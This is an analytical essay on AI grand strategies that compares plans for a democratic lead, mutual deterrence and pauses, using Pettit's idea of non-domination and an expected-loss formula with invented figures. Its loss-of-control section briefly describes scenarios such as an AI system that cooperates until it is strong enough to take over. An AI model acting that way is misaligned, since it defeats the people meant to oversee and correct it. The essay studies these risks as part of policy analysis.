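# How AI grand strategies weigh domination against war and loss of control

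## The proposals and the goods they trade

AI grand strategies are plans for how states should handle the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several appeared between 2023 and 2025, from technology executives, a former OpenAI researcher and a few research and advocacy groups. They differ on who should hold the most capable systems, a question that involves choosing between two dangers. If one country or bloc won the race, it might be strong enough to prevent a great-power war and stop anyone else from rushing out an unsafe system, but it would hold unchecked power over everyone outside it. If several rivals kept pace with one another, they would stay independent, but they might go to war or cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind.

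*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two reasons for a state to fear another state's rush to develop AI. If the other state loses control of its AI, every state is in danger. If it keeps control, it directly threatens the survival of its peers. Better safety work would ease the fear of an accident but not the fear of domination. Most grand strategies accept some of one danger to reduce the other, and almost none specify how much.

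### What a winner would win

Authors use the word superintelligence rather loosely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, notes that it can mean AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain or the combined intelligence of humanity. For grand strategy, the important question is what such a system would do for the state that owns it. The central idea is the decisive lead, an advantage in AI large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals.

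The argument that such a lead is possible begins with AI systems doing most of the work of AI research themselves. From then on, the best systems set the pace of progress, so their owner's small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then turns the same systems to weapons research and eventually can disable its rivals' defences with little loss or risk to itself, which Amadori and colleagues call a decisive strategic advantage. Estimates of how large the starting gap must be are guesswork. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, suggests in Situational Awareness (2024) that one to three years would be enough, and that a few months might do if progress became very fast.

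Military advantage also comes in degrees. A state with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralize those deterrents, perhaps by locating every nuclear submarine. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive lead in the full sense, because the state that held it would have "the fate of rivals subject to its will".

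A decisive lead makes possible a unipolar outcome, in which one state or bloc holds decisive power. In a multipolar outcome, several hold each other in check. The dominant power in a unipolar world could be an American president, a coalition of democracies or a chartered international body. Some experts expect no one to gain that much power. Amadori and colleagues group them under a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over much of the work people do now but won't give any state the means to prevail over all the others. For people who hold this view, which state wins is a much less urgent question, though concentrated wealth and influence remain a worry.

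Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct or stop advanced AI. Its main cause would be misalignment, in which AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. Amadori and colleagues report a wide range of scenarios, from a single system that cooperates until it is strong enough to take over, to people handing economic and political functions to AI one after another until they have no means of control left. Those who expect a decisive lead and those who expect loss of control agree about most things, including how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether the operators of a superintelligence could control it. If they could, the winner of the race would gain the power to rule everyone else; otherwise, nobody would win. The strategies aim to avoid two catastrophes, loss of control and a great-power war of comparable scale.

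### The kindly master

In writing about AI, "domination" often means winning by a wide margin. Political philosophers use the word in a more exact sense, which Philip Pettit of Princeton has done the most to develop. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) traces the idea to Rome, where *dominatio* was the relationship that made a slave dependent on his master's will. His favourite illustration is a slave with a kind master. In an interview with Persuasion, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he describes a master who is gentle, lets the slave do more or less as he likes, and is so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The Romans still considered this slave unfree, because everything he did depended on his master allowing it.

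Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, turns the example into a definition. A person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has the power to interfere arbitrarily with one of the options, meaning intentionally and without the person's permission or control. Interference includes force, removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and deceiving or manipulating the person who is choosing. Freedom in this sense is non-domination. Unlike non-interference, it depends on what would happen if the powerful changed their minds, as well as on what actually happens.

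People can avoid interference while still being dominated, or be free from domination while facing constant interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that if freedom were only non-interference, a slave who learned to read his master's moods and so avoided the whip would grow freer with practice, which most people find absurd. The same entry also describes a community whose rules regulate life down to the tiniest detail, always through known and non-arbitrary procedures. Its members escape domination but have hardly any choices left, and few outsiders would want to join them. Non-interference therefore seems to be worth something by itself, so a comparison of AI strategies has to consider both it and non-domination.

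Some philosophers doubt that non-domination and non-interference are separate goods. William Paley in the eighteenth century, and Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer more recently, have argued that "non-domination" is an obscure term for *secure* non-interference. Pettit replies that interference can be made unlikely either by improving the master's character or by reducing his mastery, and that only reducing his mastery makes anyone freer. The dispute matters a good deal for AI, because people under a hegemon that reliably left them alone would lose almost nothing on Paley's view but would still lose something on Pettit's. Pettit's reply shows that the distinction exists, but not how much the difference is worth. In practice the gap may also be narrower than it looks, since governments change hands, and even someone who cares only about interference has reason to worry about who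 will inherit a decisive lead.

Power can be large without being arbitrary. In one of Pettit's examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and orders him to return them only with at least twenty-four hours' notice. Bob can then keep her from the alcohol, but only on her terms. Philosophers disagree about how to generalise the case. Some hold that power stops being arbitrary once it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone knows. Others require that the people subject to the power control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A dominant coalition that published strict rules for its own conduct and kept them would pass the rule-based test but fail the democratic one unless outsiders had a say in the rules.

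Non-domination also comes in degrees and is one good among several. The Encyclopedia describes its weight relative to other goods as a question that republican theory, which takes non-domination as its central value, has yet to settle. Pettit has sketched a pragmatic case for giving it priority, which is that a government must secure many other goods in order to promote it. That argument concerns ordinary politics and doesn't establish how to weigh a people's independence against, for example, a one-in-ten chance of losing control of AI.

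### From persons to peoples

Colonies were an early test of whether the idea applies to whole peoples. Suppose an empire leaves a colony mostly alone, the colony revolts, and its new government passes more laws than the empire ever did. If freedom means the absence of interference, independence has made the colonists less free. But in 1769 Joseph Priestley called the lightly governed American colonies a case of servitude, because the power to make them pay one penny was also a power to take "the last penny they have". Pettit gave Persuasion another example from the same decade, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act but declared in an associated act that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished.

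In Pettit's account, a people is the body of individuals whom a state rules and claims to speak for. To be free, it must meet two conditions. First, its members must control the state, so they are unfree even under a benevolent despot or colonial governor. Second, no outside body may have the power to interfere arbitrarily with the state. Pettit's examples of such bodies include stronger states, multinational corporations, terrorist networks and the World Bank. The second condition follows from the first, because if a foreign power can steer the state's decisions, the citizens no longer control it alone, and the foreign power can impose its will on them through their own government. Pettit thinks that dominating a corporate body harms the individuals who make it up, not the body as such.

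His rough test is whether the representatives of different countries can talk straight to one another, without any of them being forced into "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". He cites the political theorists Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni for a defence of this picture broadly in line with his own, and cites their article *What is a Free State?* for the point that external freedom is part of the definition of a free people. He draws on Ronzoni's separate work on sovereignty to argue that peoples need an international order to define and protect their liberties.

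Self-determination, a people's power to run its own affairs, has limits in Pettit's account. His "sovereign liberties" are choices that every people could exercise at once. They exclude interfering with other peoples and making one-sided contributions to global harms such as climate change or antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Pettit does not discuss AI, but an attempt to build superintelligence that endangered everyone would seem to be excluded too. He also distinguishes constraints that a people accepts by treaty from those it does not endorse. A worldwide ban on superintelligence could be either kind, depending on whether states had a real chance to shape or refuse it.

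His theory gives less guidance about people who live under autocracies. The argument depends on citizens' control of their state, and where they have none, an outside power arguably takes nothing from them. But a foreign hegemon could also take away their chance of remaking their constitution on their own terms, which looks like a loss. For example, counting the citizens of China as newly dominated under an American-led order would add more than a billion people to the total.

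Wood's *Republican International Relations* considers two ways states might escape domination by one another. Under "reciprocal power", each state is strong enough to deter the others from interfering. Under "constitutional provision", a common authority removes their power to interfere. Wood finds reciprocal power problematic in principle and in practice, and concludes that we must work towards a global state. Pettit assumes that separate states will persist, though he allows that a world state might better serve the ideal of non-domination. The AI proposals divide in the same way. Rivals who threaten to sabotage each other's projects rely on reciprocal power, and a joint institution would be a form of constitutional provision.

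### Four kinds of domination

Writers on AI strategy use the language of domination for several relationships, sometimes in the same sentence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, warn that AI-driven surveillance might enable an unshakable totalitarian regime, "transforming governance at home and leverage abroad". The regime's own citizens and people abroad are different victims, and protecting one group may do nothing for the other.

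When advocates of a democratic victory warn of domination, they mostly mean domination by a rival autocracy. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate". Aschenbrenner expects that a dictator with superintelligence could impose his will on other countries, and names the Chinese Communist Party as the most likely danger.

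Both men pay far less attention to their own coalition's domination of outsiders. A coalition with overwhelming military superiority could interfere with any country outside it, whether or not it ever chose to. Elections inside the coalition offer outsiders limited protection, because an American president answers to American voters, not to a farmer in Vietnam. Democracies may well interfere less than autocracies would, which is a good reason to prefer them as winners. But the farmer would still be dominated, because the coalition could interfere whenever it chose.

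A government or firm can also dominate its own citizens. *Situational Awareness* describes how a robotic army and police force that obeyed a single leader perfectly would remove the risk of coups and popular rebellions. Aschenbrenner has dictators in mind, but an elected government that replaced its soldiers with obedient machines would remove the same check on its power. Firms matter here because they build the systems. Amodei expects his strategy to require close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, which leaves open which would answer to the other. His January 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems have the maturity to wield such power.

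Domination of humans by AI is the hardest kind to fit into the theory. Amadori and colleagues describe loss of control as ending in extinction or in humanity's "permanent subjugation", which sounds like domination. But Pettit holds that domination exists only between agents, individual or corporate, and he had people and organisations in mind. A superintelligence that pursued goals and overrode human choices would plausibly qualify as an agent, but a sprawl of automated systems that nobody could switch off might not, and would be closer to a natural disaster. Either way, loss of control already counts as a catastrophe, so listing it under domination as well would count the same harm twice.

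### The strategies

Amodei proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies gains superiority in AI and offers benefits to those who join on its terms. Aschenbrenner argues for a decisive American lead at the head of a democratic alliance. Hendrycks and colleagues center their strategy on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

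Other authors propose pooling AI development or stopping it. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people do. Miotti and other colleagues published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement in 2025.

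| Author | Date | Who should hold the most capable AI | What others get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2024 | A coalition of democracies | A share of AI's benefits in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | 2024 | The United States, leading a democratic alliance | Non-interference and peaceful benefits, within a regime of nonproliferation and safety norms |
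| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2025 | No single state; rival powers check each other | Protection against any one state's monopoly, through the threat of sabotage |
| Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis | 2023 | A single international consortium | A share of the benefits for states that sign |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | Nobody, for twenty years | The same prohibition for every country |
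| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2025 | Nobody, until development can go ahead safely | Continued use of today's AI applications |

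## How to infer a strategy's weights from what it recommends

Anyone who recommends a strategy accepts its dangers over those of the alternatives. If the author also indicates roughly how likely each danger is, a reader can work out the strategy's implied weight, which is how bad domination could be before the recommendation stopped making sense.

Economists use a similar method, called revealed preference, to infer what people prefer from what they choose (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026, *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*). A consumer who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. She knows what is in each basket, but a state that picks an AI strategy doesn't know which outcome it will get. Inferring a strategy's weights therefore requires its author's estimates of risk as well as the author's choice. If the author gives those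 estimates in words, the reader has to supply the numbers and say so.

### Putting the outcomes on one scale

The first step is to list the outcomes and assign each a loss, on a scale where catastrophe is 1 and a peaceful world in which several powers hold each other in check is 0. Loss of control always counts as 1. A great-power war has a loss of ω (omega), which is 1 if the war is comparable in scale to loss of control and less if it is smaller. Dominance by the author's own coalition has a loss of F, and dominance by a rival has a loss of A.

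These weights can be read as bets. An F of 0.1 means that certain dominance by one's own side would be as bad as a 10% chance of catastrophe. Someone with that weight would accept a 9% risk of catastrophe to prevent the dominance, but not an 11% risk.

The second step is to multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results. If k is the chance of loss of control, w the chance of great-power war, f the chance of dominance by one's own coalition and r the chance of dominance by a rival, the expected loss of a strategy is

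L = k + ωw + Ff + Ar

Each possible future should count only once, under its worst feature, so a devastating war that leaves one power dominant counts toward w. The remaining probability is for a peaceful balance, which adds nothing to the loss. In an invented example, an author estimates that a balance of power would bring a k of 0.15, a w of 0.05, and an f and r of 0.20 each. If the author sets ω at 1, F at 0.1 and A at 0.5, the expected loss is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.10, or 0.32. The formula has no separate term for AI's possible benefits. If an author thinks a winning coalition would deliver more of them than a balance would, the simplest way to include the difference is to lower F.

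Models of AI races have used a quantity like A for over a decade. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that when e is 0.4, a competitor regards another's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore equals A if the winner loses nothing by winning. It could exceed 1 for a team that prefers a disaster to a rival's victory, but Armstrong and colleagues leave such cases aside.

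In the simplest version of their model, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to finish first, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Teams stop cutting where the two effects cancel out, at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Here e is the enmity between teams, n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. With two teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If the enmity is halved, both teams take full precautions. So k can rise when rivals dread each other's victory more, and a reader who raises A should check whether the author's estimate of k already includes this effect.

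This model has no counterpart to F. Its teams gain from winning, and it leaves out the people they would then hold power over. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has a closer counterpart. It sets the value of cooperation at 1 and of catastrophe at 0, and measures the value of winning against these, so a state that valued technological dominance twice as highly as cooperation would give it a 2. On the scale used here, that state has an F of −1, and a state that valued winning below 1 would have a positive F. A negative F is valid and describes someone who would welcome their own side's dominance even if nobody else was threatening to dominate.

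Views on A vary enormously. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implies an A above 1. They worry that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, and someone who accepts a 10% risk to escape certain subjection has an A of at least 0.1. The physicist Arthur Compton is at the other extreme. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as saying, about the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, that it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Compton would accept a risk of that kind of at most three in a million. If we take both remarks literally and combine them, they imply an A of about three millionths. He probably never meant them as a pair, since on Hendrycks and colleagues'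 account Germany had already lost when the question came up.

### From a recommendation to a limit on F

The third step turns a preference into a number. Call the lead U, for unipolar, and the balance M, for multipolar. An author who prefers the lead must think its expected loss is no greater than that of the balance:

kU + ωwU + FfU + ArU ≤ kM + ωwM + FfM + ArM

Collecting the F terms on the left gives

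F(fU − fM) ≤ (kM − kU) + ω(wM − wU) + A(rM − rU)

The left side is the extra chance of dominance by the author's own coalition, multiplied by how bad that dominance is. The right side is the benefit of the lead, from lower chances of losing control, of war and of dominance by a rival. A term on this side is negative if the lead makes that danger worse. Dividing both sides by the rise in f gives the highest value F can have. If the author prefers the balance, the inequality reverses and the same number is the lowest value F can have.

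In another invented example, a lead raises f from 0.20 to 0.70, lowers k from 0.15 to 0.10 and changes nothing else. For someone with those beliefs to endorse the lead, 0.50 × F can be at most 0.05, so F can be at most 0.10. They must therefore think that dominance by their own coalition is no more than a tenth as bad as catastrophe. The table shows how this ceiling on F changes when the lead has other effects. In every row, f rises from 0.20 to 0.70, A is 0.5 and ω is 1.

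| What else the lead does (invented figures) | Right-hand side | F is at most |
|---|---|---|
| k falls from 0.15 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| k falls from 0.15 to 0.10; r falls from 0.20 to 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.075 = 0.125 | 0.25 |
| k falls from 0.15 to 0.10; r falls from 0.20 to 0.05; w rises from 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.075 − 0.05 = 0.075 | 0.15 |
| k rises from 0.15 to 0.20; r falls from 0.20 to 0.05 | −0.05 + 0.075 = 0.025 | 0.05 |
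| k rises from 0.15 to 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Small changes in the author's beliefs change the ceiling a lot. If the author thinks a lead would raise k to 0.20 instead of lowering it to 0.10, and would hold back a rival just as well, the ceiling drops from 0.25 to 0.05. Because the lead adds 50 percentage points to f, each point of change in k shifts the ceiling on F by two points. If the lead added only 10 points to f, each point of k would shift the ceiling by ten, making it so sensitive to k that it would hardly be worth reporting.

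The ceiling on F also depends on A, which the reader usually has to guess. If k falls to 0.10 and r to 0.05, an A of 1 allows an F of up to 0.40, while an A of 0.1 allows only 0.13. A single recommendation can't determine both weights, so it's best to give them together. A recommendation with a condition attached is more informative. An author who would back a lead that cut k by five points, but not one that cut it by one point, has an F between 0.02 and 0.10 if nothing else changes.

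In an example from Katzke and Futerman that fits the formula, the United States believes that a superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The example treats those two endings as equally bad, so A is 1, and a state that puts its own survival first will build, since 0.10 is less than 0.20. The example counts no loss from American dominance. If the United States would dominate everyone else whenever it kept control, f would rise from 0 to 0.90, and building would be better only if F were 0.11 or less. A lower A also weakens the case for building. If the whole 20% were Chinese dominance and A were 0.5, the two losses would be equal even with F at zero.

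*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), uses the same kind of threshold for a different unknown, which is how bad loss of control must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing the catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas imply that a state should pause once C is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win if its rival is also pausing, or about 8.9 times if its rival is racing.

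On a scale where catastrophe is 1 and a safe win is 0, these thresholds become limits on A. A state should pause if its rival also pauses and A is no more than about 0.39, but it should pause alone only if A is no more than about 0.10. A state that thought a rival's victory was a quarter as bad as catastrophe (A = 0.25) would therefore keep to a mutual pause but race if its rival raced. The state's own dominance again counts as no loss, because a safe win is the best outcome in the model.

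Strategic papers often include a payoff matrix, but the payoffs can't always go into the formula as weights. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that their matrices show only how each side ranks the outcomes, and that readers shouldn't rely much on the specific numbers. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a 10 and a mutual race a 1, but add that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint, so these payoffs don't mean that racing is ten times worse.

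### When a choice reveals nothing

A choice reveals a weight only when the considerations conflict. In the last row of the table, the lead makes loss of control more likely and has no offsetting benefit, so someone who hates domination and someone who doesn't care about it will both reject the lead. Their refusal shows only that F is at least −0.10, meaning that they don't want power for their own side enough to accept five extra points of catastrophic risk.

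*The Manhattan Trap* illustrates the problem. Katzke and Futerman reject a race to superintelligence because it could start a war, because the winner might lose control, and because even a controlled system could end democracy in the country that built it. The third danger is a form of domination, but over the winner's own citizens. Their conclusion would hold even if the domination of every other country had no weight. They also adopt several assumptions from supporters of racing for the sake of argument, including that states value their own survival above all. Any weights inferred from that argument belong to the position they criticise and may not be their own. They do agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, assuming the United States stays democratic. This ranks F below A but doesn't give the size of either.

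The same difficulty arises with Hendrycks and colleagues. They object to an American superintelligence project partly because they expect China to respond while it is under way, and someone with an F of zero could fully accept that objection.

Endorsements can be just as uninformative. Suppose an author thinks a balance carries a 60% chance of loss of control and a lead only 5%. If f again rises from 0.20 under a balance to 0.70 under a lead, F could be as high as 1.1, so the author could recommend the lead even while believing that dominance by any coalition, including their own, was as bad as human extinction. An endorsement is more informative when the author concedes that the rejected strategy has some advantage. An author who accepted that a balance was five percentage points more likely than a lead to end in loss of control, but still recommended the balance, would have an F of at least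 0.10 if nothing else differed.

Critics of revealed preference theory have long made the related point that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that this shows only that the theorist must include a limited amount about a person's state of mind when describing the options she is choosing between. In AI strategy, those options depend on what the author believes about treaties. An author who thinks no treaty could be verified is choosing between a lead and an uncontrolled race, while one who trusts inspectors is choosing between a lead and a treaty. Both might recommend the lead, but the reader has to use a different M for each.

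A shopper pays for what she picks, but someone writing a strategy paper to persuade a government may choose arguments that will appeal to its officials and leave out what matters most to the writer.

### Four questions for the text

When the choice does not determine F, the rest of the text may narrow it down. The fourth step is to ask what the author lists as a cost, whose consent the plan needs, what the plan makes conditional or revocable, and what limits would bind the winner.

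The harms an author lists are the easiest part to find. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers in an AI race: a rival might overtake the United States, the race might cause a war, and humans might lose control of AI. They don't list domination of other countries by one's own side, though they mention that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. This omission doesn't show that they give such domination no weight. They argue that avoiding a race is in the vital interest of both the United States and China, and they can make that argument without mentioning what victory would do to everyone else. The right entry for F in a case like this is "not stated", plus any bound that follows from the recommendation. If an author does list harm to outsiders, F is above zero, and the reader can look for signs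 of how large it is.

Consent matters because power that people have agreed to, and can refuse, is not domination in Pettit's sense. It therefore matters who gets to refuse. Katzke and Futerman complain that a superintelligence built in a race would come out of a secret process without input from the American public, but that public's agreement would not give people elsewhere any power to refuse. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Roussel and colleagues report that it calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The quoted passage doesn't specify which public, and requiring the world's agreement would be very different from requiring only America's.

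The same statement also helps show what can be undone. The prohibition it calls for would end once both conditions were met, while a decisive lead has no obvious end point. If an author describes a lead as temporary, the reader can look for the event that would end it and for someone other than the winner with the power to bring it about. Gifts need the same scrutiny, since a winner that can withdraw the money, medicine or protection it gives other states still dominates them.

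Limits on the winner vary widely in strength. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would have to obey moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. If that worked, it would constrain the operators, whereas a promise of good behaviour would leave their power unchanged.

A limit on the winner is easy to count twice. If it really binds the winner, it makes domination less likely, so it belongs in f. It shouldn't also lower F, which measures how bad domination is when it happens. Promises and good intentions don't change f, but they make interference less likely, which lowers F a good deal on Paley's view of freedom and less on Pettit's. Two careful readers can therefore get different weights from the same paragraph.

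### Weights and constraints

So far we have assumed that every outcome can be traded off against others. An author may instead hold that no gain justifies giving up a people's independence, in which case it makes no sense to ask what F is.

The best-known version of this idea comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who gave certain basic liberties "lexical priority" over other goods. The name refers to alphabetical order, where a word beginning with A comes before one beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Whitfield, in *The Priority of Liberty*, quotes Rawls's definition, in which a principle applies only once the principles before it are fully met or do not apply. The earlier principles have "absolute weight", so they never need to be balanced against the later ones. Rawls also places fair access to public office above economic gains for the poor. *Rationality and the Structure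 of the Self, Volume I* gives two examples of what this ranking forbids: a hereditary but benevolent aristocracy, and welfare payments to needy people in return for a ban on their running for office. A coalition that offered poor countries a share of AI's benefits in return for giving up their say in how it used its power would be proposing something similar.

Even Rawls's ranking allows a state to restrict basic liberties for the sake of greater liberty for everyone. So someone who put non-domination first could still accept a coalition's supremacy if it were the only way to prevent a harsher and more permanent supremacy. They would be comparing f with r and ignoring wealth and perhaps k.

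That last possibility is a problem for strict priority. In the formula, strict priority amounts to an infinite F, so one extra chance in a million of dominance by one's own side would outweigh any reduction in the risk of losing control. Almost any strategy shifts f slightly, so k would almost never matter. Maloberti makes a similar complaint about a free-market theory built on Rawls's framework, arguing that the lexical ordering leaves the theory's concern for social justice with "very little weight". Devon Cass observes that Rawls and his supporters have said relatively little in defence of the priority of liberty. Few people who thought hard about extinction would accept a constraint this strict, but a milder one is easier to defend. An author might refuse any plan that pushed f above some level, or any plan that its subjects had no chance to reject, and weigh risks in the ordinary way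 among the remaining plans.

Someone might instead put human survival first, as Compton's remark suggests he did. They would accept any amount of domination for any reduction in k, and would care about F only when choosing between two equally safe plans. Their recommendations would all imply a tiny F, even if they hated domination as much as anyone.

A reader can tell a constraint from a heavy weight by looking at how the author treats extreme cases. Strong language proves little, because people often call something unthinkable and then do it when the alternative gets bad enough. Suppose an author refuses to let any coalition dominate when the alternative carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, but would give way at 90%. If nothing else differs, that author has a weight, and it lies between the value that would make the two options equally bad at 15% and the value that would do so at 90%. If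 the author would still refuse at 90%, the reader should state the constraint in words and leave F blank.

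## A coalition of democracies that wins first and shares later

Amodei calls the entente strategy his "current guess" at how democracies should handle powerful AI. It takes up only a few paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity. Amodei thinks AI will improve health more or less by default, but he sees no strong reason to expect the same for democracy or peace. AI will make surveillance and propaganda more effective, and autocrats depend on both. He concludes that democracies will have to fight for the outcome they want and will need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

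### From chips to an "eternal 1991"

The coalition starts by securing its own hardware supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. He estimates that China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing frontier chips, and thinks the critical period will probably fall within those years.

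The coalition then turns its lead into military superiority. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Schneider asked Amodei how AI progress would translate into national power. Amodei answered by imagining a country that gains 10 million people, all of them Nobel Prize winners in any field. They would speed up its economy and science, and could control swarms of drones and analyse intelligence.

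The strategy combines a "stick", military superiority, with a "carrot", a share of AI's benefits. The coalition offers this share to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology, and Aschenbrenner proposes a similar one.

Each new supporter leaves the holdouts more isolated. Amodei hopes that even the coalition's worst adversaries will eventually find it better to stop competing, collect the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe. The benefits reward a holdout for giving in, while the chip controls and military superiority make competing hopeless. If a country gave in because it feared defeat, the coalition would have interfered with it in Pettit's sense, even if there was no fighting and the country ended up richer.

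Amodei is unclear about how long the coalition's advantage should last. He writes that it needs a clear lead, "even just a temporary one", but the outcome he hopes for is an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and for a while it seemed plausible that liberal democracy had triumphed for good, as the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had suggested. The two phrases could be compatible if "temporary" describes the least the strategy needs and "eternal" the best it could achieve. A short technical lead might produce a lasting political settlement, for instance if the holdouts stopped building their own systems before they caught up. But then only the technical lead is temporary, and outsiders have no assurance that the coalition's power over them would ever end. Amodei doesn't name an event that would end it, or anyone outside the coalition who could. An admiring writer in Arena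 Magazine's *Life, Liberty and Superintelligence* interprets the essay as a vision in which AI might secure "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies".

F, the loss from dominance by one's own coalition, depends heavily on how long the lead lasts. If rivals caught up after five years, outsiders would have spent five years at the coalition's mercy, a small loss compared with losing their independence for good. A reader who takes the word "temporary" literally will therefore set F much lower than one who takes "eternal" literally.

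### What the coalition asks of outsiders

In the 2024 essay, Amodei worries mostly about harms that autocracies would cause. He wants democracies to have the upper hand so that autocracies can't overpower them, and so that they can prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. Preventing those abuses requires power over outsiders, which he treats as an argument for the strategy rather than a drawback. He also wants democracies to win an "information war" by supplying news and AI services through channels that autocracies can't block or monitor. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia.

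Pettit's theory gives this plan some support, since it provides little basis for objecting to an outside power that weakens a dictator. Amodei adds that democracies probably won't need to deliver propaganda, only to counter attacks and let information flow. Still, a coalition that could open any country's information system could also fill it with whatever it liked, and the people using that system would have to trust it not to.

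Amodei cares about self-determination. Earlier in the essay he imagines AI "finance ministers and central bankers" that could bring rapid growth to poor countries, and asks how to get governments to adopt them while respecting that principle. He also thinks it would be wrong to coerce people who turn down AI's benefits. But he raises neither concern when he discusses the entente. His F is therefore probably above zero for friendly countries, though he gives little sign of weighing it heavily against the danger from autocracies.

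A small neutral state that refused to join would miss out on the benefits, while an adversary that refused would face a superior army. Amodei's outline gives members no vote or veto over how the coalition uses its weapons. Since members receive the benefits in exchange for their support, the coalition could presumably withdraw those benefits from a country that changed its mind. The main safeguard he mentions is that the coalition will need to make "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick". In Pettit's terms, this would still be domination, because deciding wisely wouldn't reduce the coalition's power over other countries.

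### How much worse a rival's victory would be

Amodei's remark that AI-powered authoritarianism seems "too terrible to contemplate" suggests a high A, the loss from dominance by a rival, but it isn't a number. His recommendation narrows things down a little. *Machines of Loving Grace* leaves out the dangers of AI by design, and Amodei later described it as a picture of a civilisation where "the risks had been addressed". So a reader can begin by assuming that the entente changes neither the chance of losing control nor the chance of war. The inequality for the highest acceptable F then shrinks to

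F(fU − fM) ≤ A(rM − rU)

where U is now the entente and M is what would happen without it. Loss of control has dropped out, so the 2024 essay can show how F compares with A but not how either compares with catastrophe. F can be at most A multiplied by the fall in the chance of rival dominance and divided by the rise in the chance of coalition dominance.

The table gives three invented examples. In each, the entente has a 0.80 probability of leading to dominance by the coalition, a 0.10 probability of leading to dominance by a rival, and a 0.10 probability of leading to a peaceful balance.

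| Peaceful balance without the entente | Rival dominance without it | Coalition dominance without it | F is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 × A |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 × A |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 × A |

If a peaceful balance was likely without the entente, the entente mostly replaces that balance with domination by the coalition, so its supporters must think the coalition's dominance would be about a seventh as bad as a rival's. If somebody was almost certain to dominate anyway, they only have to think the coalition's dominance would be no worse than a rival's.

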